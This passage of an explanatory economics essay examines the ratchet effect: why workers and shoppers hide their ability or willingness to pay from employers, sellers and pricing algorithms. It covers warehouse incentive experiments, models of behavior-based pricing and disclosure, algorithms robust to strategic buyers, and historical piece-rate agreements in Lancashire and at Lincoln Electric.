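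When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the risk came from a data leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, those facing a leak used the assistant less than those facing the lottery. The threat of a leak did not change how they later bargained with the algorithm. This experiment doesn't test the ratchet mechanism, because the price depended on whether data leaked, not on what the person had bought. It does suggest that some people avoid revealing information about themselves because the danger is vague, rather than because they have calculated what a seller will do with the information.

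### Why the evidence is thinner than for workers

There is reasonably good laboratory evidence that people will refuse a good price to get a better one once they have seen their own price respond. The evidence that shoppers do this in ordinary life is weak. The Alibaba experiment is large and well designed, but its effect is tiny and the shoppers' motive is uncertain. None of these studies found anything comparable to the drop in output among the tree planters.

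The planters stood to gain about $380 each on the longer job, far more than the average refund of $3.10 to Amazon's customers. Few people would go without a film for a week, or keep a second account, to save $3.10.

Workers also find out what happens to someone who does too well. In the tire factory, everyone knew about the cut. Online shoppers see a price but not the reason for it, and a rise may come from demand, a random test or their own last purchase. Bó and colleagues cite a 2018 European Commission survey in which 44% of consumers said they knew about personalized pricing and understood how it worked. A similar share believed that it got them discounts, which gives them a reason to let sellers recognise them.

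Shoppers can usually buy elsewhere, too. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, skilled workers stopped hiding their ability once two firms could bid for them. In the two pricing experiments with competing vendors, each seller offered its rival's customers lower prices than it offered its own. A customer whose usual shop uses their purchase history to charge more can switch to a competitor as a new customer, without having refused purchases or hidden preferences. This protection is weaker where one seller dominates, for example on an air route with a single carrier.

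Unlike workmates on a shared piece rate, shoppers have no reason to discourage each other from buying, because a personal price affects only the person who pays it. They can still share information, as the DVD fans did.

The evidence is weak partly because holding back is hard to measure. A shopper who refuses a price she would pay looks the same as one who doesn't want the product. Researchers have no equivalent of the planters' fixed-rate blocks to show what she would have paid, and they often don't know whether the seller was using her history. Subscriptions would be better to study than DVDs because a customer deals with the same seller at every renewal, sees her own price change, and may get a lower one if she cancels.

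## Why do many people reveal themselves even when hiding would pay?

Some people in these experiments revealed themselves despite having a clear reason to hide. About two in five of the envelope stuffers who could have protected their pay by stopping at 29 kept going and had their pay cut. In Porat's experiment, most buyers let the algorithm raise a price they could have frozen for free. Perhaps the money was too little to bother with, or they never noticed that they had anything to hide.

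### A target set by your own speed

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) tested the second explanation in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, using a company that fills online orders. Its warehouse workers fetch products from storage and scan each one into a delivery container. Some products take longer to collect, so the company divided the building into 75 areas and set a target speed for each. A worker who scans 110 items an hour against a target of 100 gets credit for 1.1 standard hours. Her bonus depends on her credits for the week, starts above a quota, stops growing at a cap, and averages about 10% of weekly pay. When the company first added this bonus to the hourly wage, with fixed targets, output rose by about 12.5%, so these workers did respond to money.

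The company then wanted the targets to follow actual speeds, because the difficulty of each area kept changing. This gave workers a reason to slow down. For 40 weeks, the researchers randomly split each week's new hires, 1,294 people in all, into two groups. One group learned that their targets in weeks 7 to 9 would be halfway between their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the average speed of experienced workers. The other group's targets stayed fixed.

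Suppose the experienced workers average 100 items an hour. A worker who scans 110 an hour in weeks 4 to 6 gets a target of 105, so scanning 110 in a later hour earns her credit for only 1.05 standard hours. If she had slowed to 80 for those three weeks, her target would be 90, and the same 110 items would earn her 1.22.

Workers whose own speed would set their targets were 0.1% slower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 1.2% slowdown to a 1.0% speed-up. Among those still employed at the end of week 9, and so with the most to gain, the difference in week 6 was 0.5%, which could also be due to chance.

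A second experiment gave people longer to work it out. For ten months, the company set the same monthly targets for everyone, based on the previous month's average speed of a randomly chosen group of its 1,447 workers. Only these "rate setters" could influence the targets, and they worked 1.0% slower than the rest, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The gap reached 1.3% by the end, but the growth could be due to chance.

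This second result is weaker evidence that people missed the incentive. One rate setter among many barely moves an average, so even someone who understood the rule had little to gain from slowing down alone. The envelope stuffers also worked at nearly full speed when the group's output decided their rate and they could not talk. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because each worker affected only her own target.

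### How much slower should they have worked?

Workers slowed by only 0.1%, but a model by Abeler and colleagues implies that workers who understood the rule should have slowed by at least 5.5%. Abeler and colleagues fitted the model to the warehouse's response to the original bonus. In the online appendix to the version published in the American Economic Review (2025), they put the minimum slowdown at 5%, or around 70% if effort responds to pay about as weakly as other studies suggest.

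The 70% comes from the quota. A worker whose speed has fallen to the quota earns no bonus, so slowing further lowers her next target without reducing her current pay. The best plan in the model is to do very little for three weeks and then collect large bonuses against an easy target.

Few new employees would dare to do that, even though the company said it did not dismiss people for being slow. Someone 30% slower than average would get extra training. A fairer benchmark is a worker who refuses to slow by more than 20%. She should still slow by at least 2.3%, and by about 3% at realistic values. The gap between prediction and behavior is then much smaller than the headline figures suggest, but 2.3% is still outside the range consistent with the experiment's results.

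### What hid the incentive

*Shrouding* means that people miss a real incentive because the scheme behind it is complicated. To test for it directly, Abeler and colleagues recruited 430 workers from the same warehouse for an online experiment, where they clicked a button for pay in 90-second periods. The researchers kept the answers from the company, so nobody had to worry about looking slow.

Some participants worked under a complex rule like the warehouse's. Their target in one period was the average of their clicks in the previous period and a random number close to 300. Others had a simple rule. Their target stayed at 300, but whatever they earned in the first period came off their pay for the second, so the first period's work in effect paid nothing.

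People under the simple rule made about 338 clicks in the periods that counted against them, close to the 347 that others made when their pay was zero. People under the complex rule made about 441, although a worker who understood the rule would have made at most about 400, and perhaps none.

Afterwards, the researchers asked what strategy would earn the most money. Only 19% of people under the complex rule mentioned any reason to go slower at first, compared with 44% under the simple rule. A typical answer under the complex rule was "Click fast!" These shares probably understate how many people noticed a reason to slow down, because the question was open-ended and a person may slow down without explaining why.

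Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Workers who got two or three questions right slowed down under the complex rule, but those who got at most one right showed no sign of responding to it. In representative samples, 64% of people get at most one right. Tests of planning backwards from a goal and of weighing several choices together did not predict who responded. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, but the reflection test result held up with a second group of participants.

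That group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Abeler and colleagues also worked out which parts of the complex rule hid the incentive from this group, by starting with the simple rule and adding one complication at a time.

| Rule | Mentioned the later effect | Share of the full slowdown that people made |
|---|---|---|
| First-period earnings come off second-period pay | 80% | 98% |
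| The same, with some randomness in the target | 71% | 85% |
| Fast work now raises the later target instead of reducing later pay | 58% | 26% |
| The same, explained in standard minutes instead of money | 40% | 13% |

In the last column, 0% means working as if the later effect did not exist, and 100% means slowing down as much as would be best under the researchers' model.

The biggest drop comes when fast work raises the later target. The pay rates in this experiment suggest why. Each period paid 50 cents times the ratio of clicks to target, minus 5 cents, and the first target was 400. Someone who makes 491 clicks in each period, the average under a fixed target, earns 56 cents and then 50, or $1.06. If she makes none in the first period, her next target is only 200, and she earns $1.18 in the second period alone. But if she slows down to 391 clicks in the first period, she earns $1.01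 in total. Slowing down pays only if she slows a lot, so anyone who cautiously tried a slightly slower pace would have concluded that it was a mistake.

People who understand most of a scheme can still act much like people who understand none of it, because a small oversight can change behavior completely. In the same example, stopping in the first period means she gives up 56 cents to gain 68 cents later. If she gives the later gain only 80% of its true weight, it seems worth 54 cents, so she works at full speed. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the Mechanical Turk participants behaved as if they counted about 85% of the later effect, yet they made only 13% of the full slowdown.

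Experience did little to help people notice the incentive. The warehouse workers did the online task after the ten-month experiment, and those who had worked at the warehouse longest were no more likely to notice it. Among 154 workers who took part in both experiments, those who responded to the incentive online had also slowed down significantly more as rate setters, which suggests that the same people noticed it in both places. This makes it less likely that the others understood the rule but left the slowing down to their colleagues.

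### Why the tree planters noticed

The tree planters and envelope stuffers had little to work out, because someone had told them that fast work would mean a lower rate than slow work. The warehouse workers also knew their rule, but they had to work out how scans affected targets, how targets affected standard hours, and how standard hours affected a bonus with a quota and a cap.

The earlier laboratory results also fit this. In the rental game of Charness and colleagues, a firm that spotted a skilled worker simply charged a higher rent, and most skilled workers learned to hide. Few people hid in Chaudhuri's experiment, where a high output could raise a later quota. Abeler and colleagues point out that this setup is closer to their complex rule.

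The studies differ in other ways too, so the wording of the rule cannot explain everything. Each planter had hundreds of dollars at stake on the longer job, and the planters worked in small crews that could talk. The warehouse workers collect orders alone, spread across a building with about 900 people on a typical day, so they had little chance to learn from one another the way Taylor's machinists learned from older workers. In the old factories, rates were often cut without warning and only ever went down. Abeler and colleagues suggest that this may have angered the more alert workers enough that they explained the scheme to everyone else.

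### Who gains when workers miss it

In the theory, a learner has to pay people to reveal what they can do. The warehouse company did not have to pay, because most workers did not realize what they were giving away. Early discussions gave the researchers the impression that some managers hadn't considered that the new targets might make workers slow down.

Abeler and colleagues argue that shrouding, which kept workers from noticing the incentive to slow down, made the warehouse more efficient. If workers saw through the rule, they would deliberately work slowly and the company would lose output. It might respond with harder targets, perhaps so hard that nobody could earn a bonus, since workers have no reason to slow down to protect a bonus they cannot get. In the simulations, profit and the total gain to both sides were always higher with what actually happened than under the company's best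 scheme for workers who understand the rule.

Workers could also gain from misunderstanding the rule, because a bonus earned that way can be better than no bonus. But in the figures in the appendix to the published version, they gain only if effort responds much more strongly to pay than the studies of tax holidays cited in the paper found. At the value that Abeler and colleagues treat as reasonable, workers' misunderstanding raised the total by a little over 1% and profit by nearly 2%, while the workers lost.

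### When only some people hide

An employer or seller usually faces some people who foresee the consequences of revealing themselves and some who don't, and can't tell them apart. Patel and colleagues work out how this affects the seller in the fishmonger's two-day problem, and the table uses their formula for the seller's revenue over both days.

| Share of buyers who are sophisticated | Seller earns, per buyer |
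|---|---|
| None | 0.571 |
| 20% | 0.531 |
| 50% | 0.471 |
| 63% | 0.436 |
| 80% | 0.443 |
| All | 0.450 |

A fixed price of 0.5 earns the seller 0.5 whatever the share of sophisticated buyers, so the seller gains from using purchase history only while that share is below about 37%.

When up to 63% of buyers are sophisticated, the seller targets the naive ones, starting with a high price and cutting it for anyone who refuses. Sophisticated buyers exploit this by refusing, so revenue falls as their share grows. Above 63%, the seller earns more by starting low and raising the price after a purchase.

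The seller then earns less from a crowd with some naive buyers than from one with none, even though each naive buyer brings in more money than a sophisticated one. If everyone is sophisticated, the price after a refusal is 0.30. If a fifth of buyers are naive, someone who refuses on Monday might be a naive person who really does value the fish at less than Monday's price. The seller can no longer be sure that a refusal is a bluff, so it sometimes cuts Tuesday's price to 0.27 to sell to some of these people.

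That makes refusing more attractive to every buyer who is bluffing. To get the keenest buyers to accept on Monday, the seller has to lower Monday's price from 0.30 to about 0.284, which loses more revenue than the naive buyers bring in. The loss is about 3% at worst, and it depends on the seller being unable to commit. Patel and colleagues show that if the seller could commit, adding sophisticated buyers would only reduce revenue.

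Over a long relationship, naive buyers have the opposite effect. A few of them are enough to break the equilibrium where the seller gives the fish away every day. If one buyer in a hundred is naive, a seller who asks 0.5 every day sells to about half of the naive buyers, which earns more than giving the fish away.

Patel and colleagues give an example of what can happen instead. Buyers value the good at 1, 10 or 20, with equal probability, and nearly all are sophisticated. Each round counts two-thirds as much as the one before. The seller asks 2 in the first round. Buyers who value the good at 20 accept, and the seller charges them 10 in every later round. Everyone else refuses and pays 1 from then on.

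A buyer who values the good at 20 and accepts a first price of 2 gains 18 in the first round and 10 in every later round. The later gains are worth 20 today, for a total of 38. If he refuses, he gains nothing at first and 19 in every later round, which is also worth 38 today, so he would refuse any first price above 2. The seller earns about 8.7 in total, compared with 3 from charging everyone 1 throughout and 20 from committing to a fixed price of 10 or 20. The seller learns who the keenest buyers are but can charge them only 10 in later rounds, half of what the good is worth to them, because they would refuse anything higher.

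When some buyers are naive, the seller won't give the good away forever, but isn't guaranteed to learn much. Patel and colleagues prove a minimum revenue only for equilibria that meet two further conditions, which they consider mild. One is that the seller never sets a price above the highest value a naive buyer might still have. The minimum also falls as people become more patient. When values are spread continuously and each round counts half as much as the one before, the seller is sure to earn at least 25% of what a committed seller would get from sophisticated buyers. If each round counts nine-tenths as much, the guaranteed share is only 9%.

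### Does it pay a seller to admit to tracking?

If naive buyers are so profitable over two rounds, a seller might prefer to keep quiet about its records, and many do. In *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing* (2020), Li, Li and Wang cite a Federal Trade Commission study in which 80% of sampled websites that collected consumer information did not give clear notice of it or ask for consent. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2012 would have required online merchants to disclose whether they used personal information to set different prices.

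In their model, though, a seller does better when the law forces it to disclose. The model has the same set-up as the fishmonger's problem with only sophisticated buyers, except that the seller first decides whether to pay for a tracking system.

If buyers can see this decision, the seller doesn't track. It charges 0.5 both times and earns 0.5 per buyer. If they can't see it, they have little reason to believe a promise not to track. If they did believe it and bought whenever their value was above 0.5, a seller that secretly tracked them could charge past buyers 0.5 again and everyone else 0.25, and earn 0.5625. Buyers foresee this, so they refuse on the first day as if the seller were tracking them. The seller therefore tracks them and earns 0.45 minus the cost of the system.

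This happens when tracking costs less than about 0.015 per buyer. At costs between that and 0.0625, the seller doesn't track, but it has to convince buyers of this by setting a first price so low that the records would not be worth their cost. If tracking costs 0.04, for example, the first price has to be 0.4, and the seller earns 0.49. At higher costs, everyone can see that tracking would not pay, and the seller earns the full 0.5. Cheaper tracking can therefore hurt the seller by making its promise not to track harder to believe.

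Buyers lose from disclosure in this model because a seller has to offer a low first price when buyers expect it to track them. Without that low price, their average gain falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Li and colleagues warn that a disclosure law meant to protect consumers could make them worse off.

This conclusion assumes that buyers are already sophisticated. Naive buyers gain only 0.22 on average from a seller that tracks them, so a law that led the seller back to a fixed price would help them slightly. By a rough estimate that combines the two models, a seller with fewer than about 37% sophisticated buyers earns more by tracking quietly than by openly giving up its records and charging 0.5, if tracking costs almost nothing. A seller with a larger share of sophisticated buyers should welcome a disclosure law.

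In Li and colleagues' model, everyone who learns of the tracking also understands how it affects later prices. But when the warehouse company explained the new targets to its workers in full, at roughly a seventh-grade reading level, most of them still worked as if nothing had changed. Porat's notice that buying might change later prices also had little effect by itself on how often people bought.

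## Can a learning algorithm profit from people who know how it learns?

A seller that discloses its tracking could also publish the program that turns purchases into prices and commit to running it unchanged. It would then avoid the problem of the fishmonger, who could not promise to leave the price alone after a sale. But a sophisticated buyer could read the program and look for the refusals to buy that would lower later prices the most. Learning from naive buyers is easy because they would not do this.

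Computer scientists took up this problem because of online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space to automated bidders, with a minimum price. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that many of these auctions attract only one bidder. The minimum then works as a take-it-or-leave-it price, and one advertiser may face such prices thousands of times a day.

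### How a good learner goes wrong

A standard way to learn a price is to try several, track what each one earns, and move towards the best. Such algorithms have a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over many rounds their average revenue approaches that of the best single price in hindsight.

Suppose a buyer values each advertisement at 0.8 but accepts only prices of 0.05 or less. Every higher price earns nothing, so the algorithm settles near 0.05. Over a million rounds it earns about 50,000 instead of nearly 800,000. The guarantee still holds, because 0.05 was the best price for a buyer who behaved that way. Amin and colleagues add that a better learner is easier to fool, since it reaches the low price sooner.

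A binary search is even easier to manipulate. The price starts at 0.5, then rises after a sale and falls after a refusal, halving the range of possible values each time. An honest buyer with a value of 1 would see prices of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and would gain about 1 in total however long the sales went on. If she refuses the first price, all later prices are below 0.5, so she gives up 0.5 once and gains more than 0.5 in every later round. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) uses this case to show that one lie can push prices below half of what the good is worth to the buyer.

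Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss by *strategic regret*, the difference between what the seller earns and what it would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. If the buyer's value is always 0.8, the best fixed price is 0.8, which she would have no reason to refuse if it never changed. By this measure, the seller who ended up at 0.05 has lost about 750,000.

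They also assume that the buyer is less patient than the seller. For example, an advertiser wants to reach people soon after they have looked at a product, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. The buyer's *effective horizon*, H, is the sum of the weights she puts on all the rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. They add up to about 100 even if there are a million rounds, so she acts roughly as if there were only 100.

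### Learning slowly on purpose

Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone for selling to a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at the highest possible price, 1, cuts the price by a small fixed percentage after each refusal, and keeps it the same after a sale. For a million rounds, their formula sets the cut at about 0.1%.

For example, a buyer with a value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99 honestly refuses the first 694 prices, which are all above 0.5. She could then start buying, but one more refusal would lower every later price by about 0.0005. Her later rounds together count 99 times as much as the present one, so that cut is worth about 0.05 to her. She therefore refuses 94 more times, until buying would immediately gain her roughly that much, and starts buying at 0.455.

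The seller loses about 45,000 of the 500,000 it could have earned, compared with about 600 against an honest buyer. Amin and colleagues' simplest guarantee for Monotone caps the loss at about 200,000, but they derive it from a tighter bound of about 46,000.

One refusal halves later prices under the binary search but lowers them by only a thousandth under Monotone, so a buyer who wants a much lower price has to go without the good for hundreds of rounds. Whether she is willing to do that depends on her patience. In the table, the value is 0.5 and there are a million rounds, except in the last column, which gives a minimum that applies to every algorithm.

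| Buyer's discount factor | Effective horizon, H | Price at which she starts buying | Monotone's loss, out of 500,000 | Loss no algorithm can avoid for every value (H/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.495 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.455 | 45,000 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 83 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.045 | 455,000 | 833 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 499,500 | 83,000 |

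A seller who knows the discount factor can do better by adjusting the size of the price cuts. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give a formula that sets them at a hundredth of one percent when the factor is 0.99. The buyer then starts buying at about 0.495, and the loss falls to about 8,400. With smaller cuts, the price would take too many rounds to come down from 1.

Phased, the other algorithm in the 2013 paper, is for buyers whose value varies at random from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In every phase it first offers each price on a short list a fixed number of times, in a fixed order, whatever the buyer does. For the rest of the phase it charges the price that earned the most.

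A buyer gains nothing by lying during the second part of a phase, because those decisions don't affect any later price. During the first part, she has to lie many times to change the result. Suppose the list contains only 0.4 and 0.6, the phase lasts about a million rounds, and the algorithm tries each price 1,024 times. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the buyer's value is always 0.8. She wants the algorithm to choose 0.4, but it will choose 0.6 unless she refuses that price at least 342 times. With a discount factor of 0.99, refusing it in the last 342 trials loses her about 19, counted from the first of those refusals. The lower price that follows is worth only 0.6 to her, because it starts so late.

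The trial rounds in Phased therefore give the seller an accurate estimate and make that estimate expensive for the buyer to falsify. The seller loses revenue because it has to charge poor prices for longer than it would with an honest buyer.

### What a patient buyer can always take

The last column of the table comes from a theorem by Amin and colleagues, which shows that for any algorithm, there is some buyer value at which the seller loses at least H/12. Without discounting, H equals the number of rounds, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This fits the earlier result that a seller who can commit does no better with tracked prices than with one fixed price when the buyer cares as much about the future as the seller does.

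The proof turns the algorithm into a single sale, as the coin toss did for the two-day fish problem. The buyer states her value, and the seller picks one round at random, with probability proportional to its discount weight. She gets the price and outcome that a buyer with that value who played optimally would have got in that round. As before, she gains nothing by stating a false value.

In a single sale, though, no truthful scheme can collect nearly the full value from every buyer. Suppose a buyer values the good at either 0.5 or 1. To collect almost 0.5 from the lower-value buyer, the seller must nearly always sell at about that price. The higher-value buyer could then claim a value of 0.5 and gain almost 0.5, so the seller must leave her that much. Any scheme therefore falls at least 0.25 short of the full value for one of the two buyers. Amin and colleagues use a smaller figure, so their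 minimum loss is a cautious one. They also show that the seller can't recover the loss in later rounds, which count fully for the seller and very little for the buyer.

A seller can avoid this problem only by ignoring what it learns. If it posted prices at random, the buyer would have no reason to lie, and the seller would soon have a good estimate of her value. She would start to lie only once the algorithm used that estimate.

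The guarantees are useful only if H is small compared with the number of rounds, which may not be true in practice. In their survey *Learning in repeated auctions*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) point out that a few large firms do most of the bidding for advertising space on behalf of others. These firms meet the same seller billions of times a day and can plan for the long term.

An ordinary customer can be patient in the same sense. Someone who buys from a shop every day for ten years and discounts the future by 10% a year has an effective horizon of about 2,260 out of 3,650 rounds. If she bought every hour instead, both numbers would grow in proportion, and the seller would be no better off because it needs to be far more patient than she is.

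### Better algorithms since 2013

Mohri and Muñoz Medina showed that if an algorithm only ever lowers its prices, its loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, even against honest buyers. Small cuts take too many rounds to reach the right price, and large cuts overshoot it. Their own algorithm searches quickly but repeats every refused price many times before moving on. For a million rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, the best number of repeats is nearly 1,400. A gain 1,400 rounds from now is worth about a millionth of the same gain today, so a buyer has almost no reason to refuse a price she is willing to pay.

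The search produces at most six refused prices in a million rounds, and the guaranteed loss against a buyer with a value of 0.5 is about 4,200. At a billion rounds, that loss is about 6,300, while Monotone with well-chosen cuts would lose about 266,000. In simulations with a buyer who chose the most profitable value to fake, the new algorithm did much better than Monotone, even when neither used the discount factor.

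This algorithm must be given the number of rounds in advance, which an advertising exchange usually doesn't know. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) removes that requirement with an algorithm that never lowers a price. For a given discount factor, its loss grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. That double logarithm is about 2.6 for a million rounds and 3.0 for a billion. No algorithm that posts one price at a time can improve on that rate, even with honest buyers. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reaches the same rate when several buyers compete for each good.

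*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of rounds by offering two options at a time. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and offers the whole good for 0.42 or four-fifths of it for 0.32. (The smaller option could be a lower tier of service or an 80% chance of getting the good.) A buyer with a value of 0.55 gains 0.13 from the whole good and 0.12 from the smaller option, so they choose the whole good. A buyer with a value of 0.45 gains 0.03 and 0.04, so they choose the smaller option. The seller learns which half of the range the value is in and makes a sale either way, whereas a seller with a single price has to learn from refusals that earn nothing.

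The seller then repeats the same menu for many rounds. A buyer who wants to mislead it has to take the worse option every time, because if she ever switches, the seller stops selling to her for good. The total loss is at most a fixed multiple of H, however many rounds there are, and Zuo proves that no menu can improve on this except by making the multiple smaller.

*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) studies sellers who set prices from details of the product or the customer and may have many regular buyers. One example is a bakery that underbids for its daily milk so that the dairy will lower the price. In the paper's model, each buyer submits a sealed bid before seeing the price, and buys if the bid is at least as high. The seller learns from only a few bids, chosen by a secret coin toss, and occasionally sets the price at random. As a result,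 buyers bid close to their true values in every equilibrium.

The random prices make lying costly. A bakery with a value of 0.8 that bids 0.6 loses the milk whenever a random price falls between the two, which costs it 0.02 on average in a random-price round. If one round in ten has a random price, the average loss is 0.002 a round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bakery can gain at most about 198 later if the seller learns from that bid. To be certain of deterring this lie, the seller has to learn from fewer than about one bid in 100,000.

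Under Huh and Kandasamy's formula for keeping every bid much closer to the truth, it would learn from about one in 200 million. Their guarantee therefore matters only for very long runs, and even then some loss per round remains. The seller can reduce this loss only by learning more slowly.

### Learning something other than a price

Pricing is an unusually hard case for a learning algorithm. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds, such as a guard and a thief or an employer and a worker. Both sides care equally about the future, which would make learning useless to a seller. But when the responding side's payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that learning helps the committed side approaches one as the number of possible types of person grows.

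Pricing differs from most other games in how much people lose by imitating someone else. At the best fixed price, some buyer is always just willing to buy and loses nothing by refusing. In most other games, the best fixed policy leads some group of people to act differently from everyone else, and they would lose something by acting otherwise. The learner can repeat that policy for many rounds and use what it has learned only in the last one. A person who pretends then loses something in every round for a single chance to benefit.

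One of their small numerical games can be retold with an employer who assigns a day or evening shift and a worker who chooses between stockroom work and serving customers. Stockroom work earns the employer 5 on either shift, while serving customers earns 7 in the evening and 2 by day. Half of all workers always prefer the stockroom. The other half prefer serving customers by day, when serving is worth 7 to them and the stockroom is worth 5. In the evening they prefer the stockroom, which is then worth 4 to them, while serving is worth 3.

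The employer does best by assigning the evening shift first. If the worker serves customers on that shift, a coin toss decides the next one. Otherwise, the next shift is also an evening. A sociable worker who serves customers both times gets 3 and then an average of 5, the same total of 8 she would get from two evenings in the stockroom. She has no reason to hide her preference, because the employer uses it partly in her favor. The employer averages 5.375 a shift, compared with 5.167 from the best schedule that ignores what workers do.

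That is a gain of only 4%, and Albert and colleagues prove that learning helps without showing that the gain is large. Real conflicts also aren't drawn at random, and a learner whose gain is always the other person's loss is still in nearly the same position as the seller. The method also needs the full commitment that Albert and colleagues assume, because a learner who used the answer early would give people a reason to hide their preferences again.

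Slow learning carries over more directly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) applies it to guarding targets, pricing, and classifying people who can change how they appear. An attacker who knows the guards learn might strike a less attractive target for a while to draw them away from the one it wants.

If the guards wait D rounds before responding to any attack, and no round is worth more than 1, the attacker can gain at most γ^D/(1 − γ) by misleading them, where γ is the attacker's discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is about 37 for a delay of 100 rounds and 0.004 for a delay of 1,000. Without such a delay, manipulation is a danger in other settings as well as pricing. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a learner that sets incentives, and recalls that exploring first and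 then fixing a policy works with someone who thinks only of the present. A person who looks ahead may do best by acting in a way that makes the learner's loss grow with every round.

Delay also does more harm when the learner is meant to serve the person. A seller who waits 1,000 rounds before using an answer loses some revenue, but a music service that ignored a listener's last 1,000 choices would be of little use. Zuo's menus rely on a threat to stop selling to anyone who changes their choice, which makes sense only if tastes stay fixed. The pricing algorithms succeed when the buyer pays almost everything the good is worth to her, so a buyer who reads the program has good reason to dislike the most successful ones.

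Zuo also finds that, with one buyer, a seller can earn as much by inferring the buyer's value from choices as by asking for it outright, and vice versa. So asking people what they want doesn't remove their reason to hide it, because that reason depends on how the learner uses the answer.

All of these guarantees assume that the buyer finds the best response to the published program. Professional bidders may come close. Both early papers cite evidence from 2007 that advertisers in search auctions behaved strategically. But *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best play against a known learning algorithm can be hard even for a computer. Most of the warehouse workers failed to see through a far simpler rule, so a seller who slows its learning to guard against perfect strategists may be doing so unnecessarily for most of its customers.

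## What has made people willing to reveal themselves?

An algorithm that learns slowly discourages people from misleading it by making them give up more to do so. Employers and sellers have more often tried to change what happens to people after they reveal themselves. The oldest way is to promise not to change the piece rate, but firms have found that promise very hard to keep.

### Keeping the rate

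Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that competing firms are bound to break it. They look at the new methods that workers think up on the job and keep to themselves if they expect a pay cut. Huberman (1995), in *When Piece Rates Work*, gives the reasoning.

Suppose a shop pays 10 cents a piece and its workers make 100 pieces a day, so they earn $10, the going wage. They find a better method, make 150 pieces a day and earn $15. One of them then opens his own shop, teaches the method to people who usually earn $10, and pays them 7 cents a piece. They gladly accept, because at 150 pieces they earn $10.50. The new shop spends 3 cents less on each piece and can undercut the old one, whose owner has to cut the rate or lose his customers, even if he sincerely promised not to cut it. Workers who expect this won't show him the method.

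Both sides lose when workers hold back effort to avoid a rate cut. In Huberman's account, employers would most like to get full effort and then cut the rate, but they prefer full effort at a steady rate to slow work. If the two sides expect to deal with each other for many years, workers can punish a cut by slowing down, and that threat may stop the employer from cutting. It won't stop him if he is about to lose his customers to a rival.

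Lancashire's cotton spinners overcame this problem in the nineteenth century. Huberman (1991) studied the record books of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm, whose spinners would not raise their output without a share of the gains. The firm had to accept stable piece rates, which the Manchester price list of 1829 recorded. By the end of the century, two regional lists, Bolton's for fine yarn and Oldham's for coarse, set the earnings of 75% of Lancashire's spinners. Employers moved pay 5 to 10% above or below the standard as trade rose and fell, but did not change the lists. Huberman finds that from about 1850, greater effort by workers contributed significantly to output growth, and earnings rose with it.

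A district-wide list set labor costs for every mill, so a neighbor could not easily undercut a firm that kept its word. Workers also moved around less from the middle of the century, and in a specialized district both sides could see who had broken the agreement.

Fall River, Massachusetts, is a useful comparison because many of its first mule spinners came from Lancashire and fought for the same steady rates. But spinners in Fall River moved readily between mills, regions and trades, and employers kept cutting rates throughout the century. Technology also changed faster in Fall River, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most. Huberman thinks rate cuts are almost unavoidable when a firm buys new equipment, but unjustified when the gains come from the workers' own skill.

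Carmichael and MacLeod's other example is Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland. According to a University of Alberta timeline, the company has paid by the piece since 1915 and changes its rates after technological changes, so it never promised to freeze them permanently. Solman reports in *Cleveland company welds job security with profits* that workers with three years' service are guaranteed at least 30 hours a week, and that the company hasn't laid anyone off for economic reasons since the Second World War. Without the guarantee, a worker who found a way to build a welder in half the time might put himself or a workmate out of a job, even if the rate never changed.

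Lincoln also has an elected advisory board that has met with the president since 1914, though the president can veto its decisions. According to *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric*, a set of teaching notes, the board seems to exist so that workers can report managers' mistakes before those mistakes destroy trust and bring back the ratchet effect.

FEE, an American free-market advocacy group, reports that the labor Lincoln Electric needed to build a 200-amp welder fell from about 113 hours in 1921 to about 16 in 1944. Better machinery must account for some of that. Jackson, Schuler and Werner (2018), in *Managing Human Resources*, put the company's first annual bonus, in 1934, at about 25% of wages, and more recent bonuses at close to a full year's wages. According to Time's *Lincoln Electric*, the company dominates its market and pushed out General Electric. A firm that far ahead is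 less threatened by a rival with a lower rate, though the lead may itself be a result of the scheme. Executives from other large firms regularly visit to learn how the scheme works, yet job guarantees like Lincoln's remain rare in North America.

### Somewhere else to go

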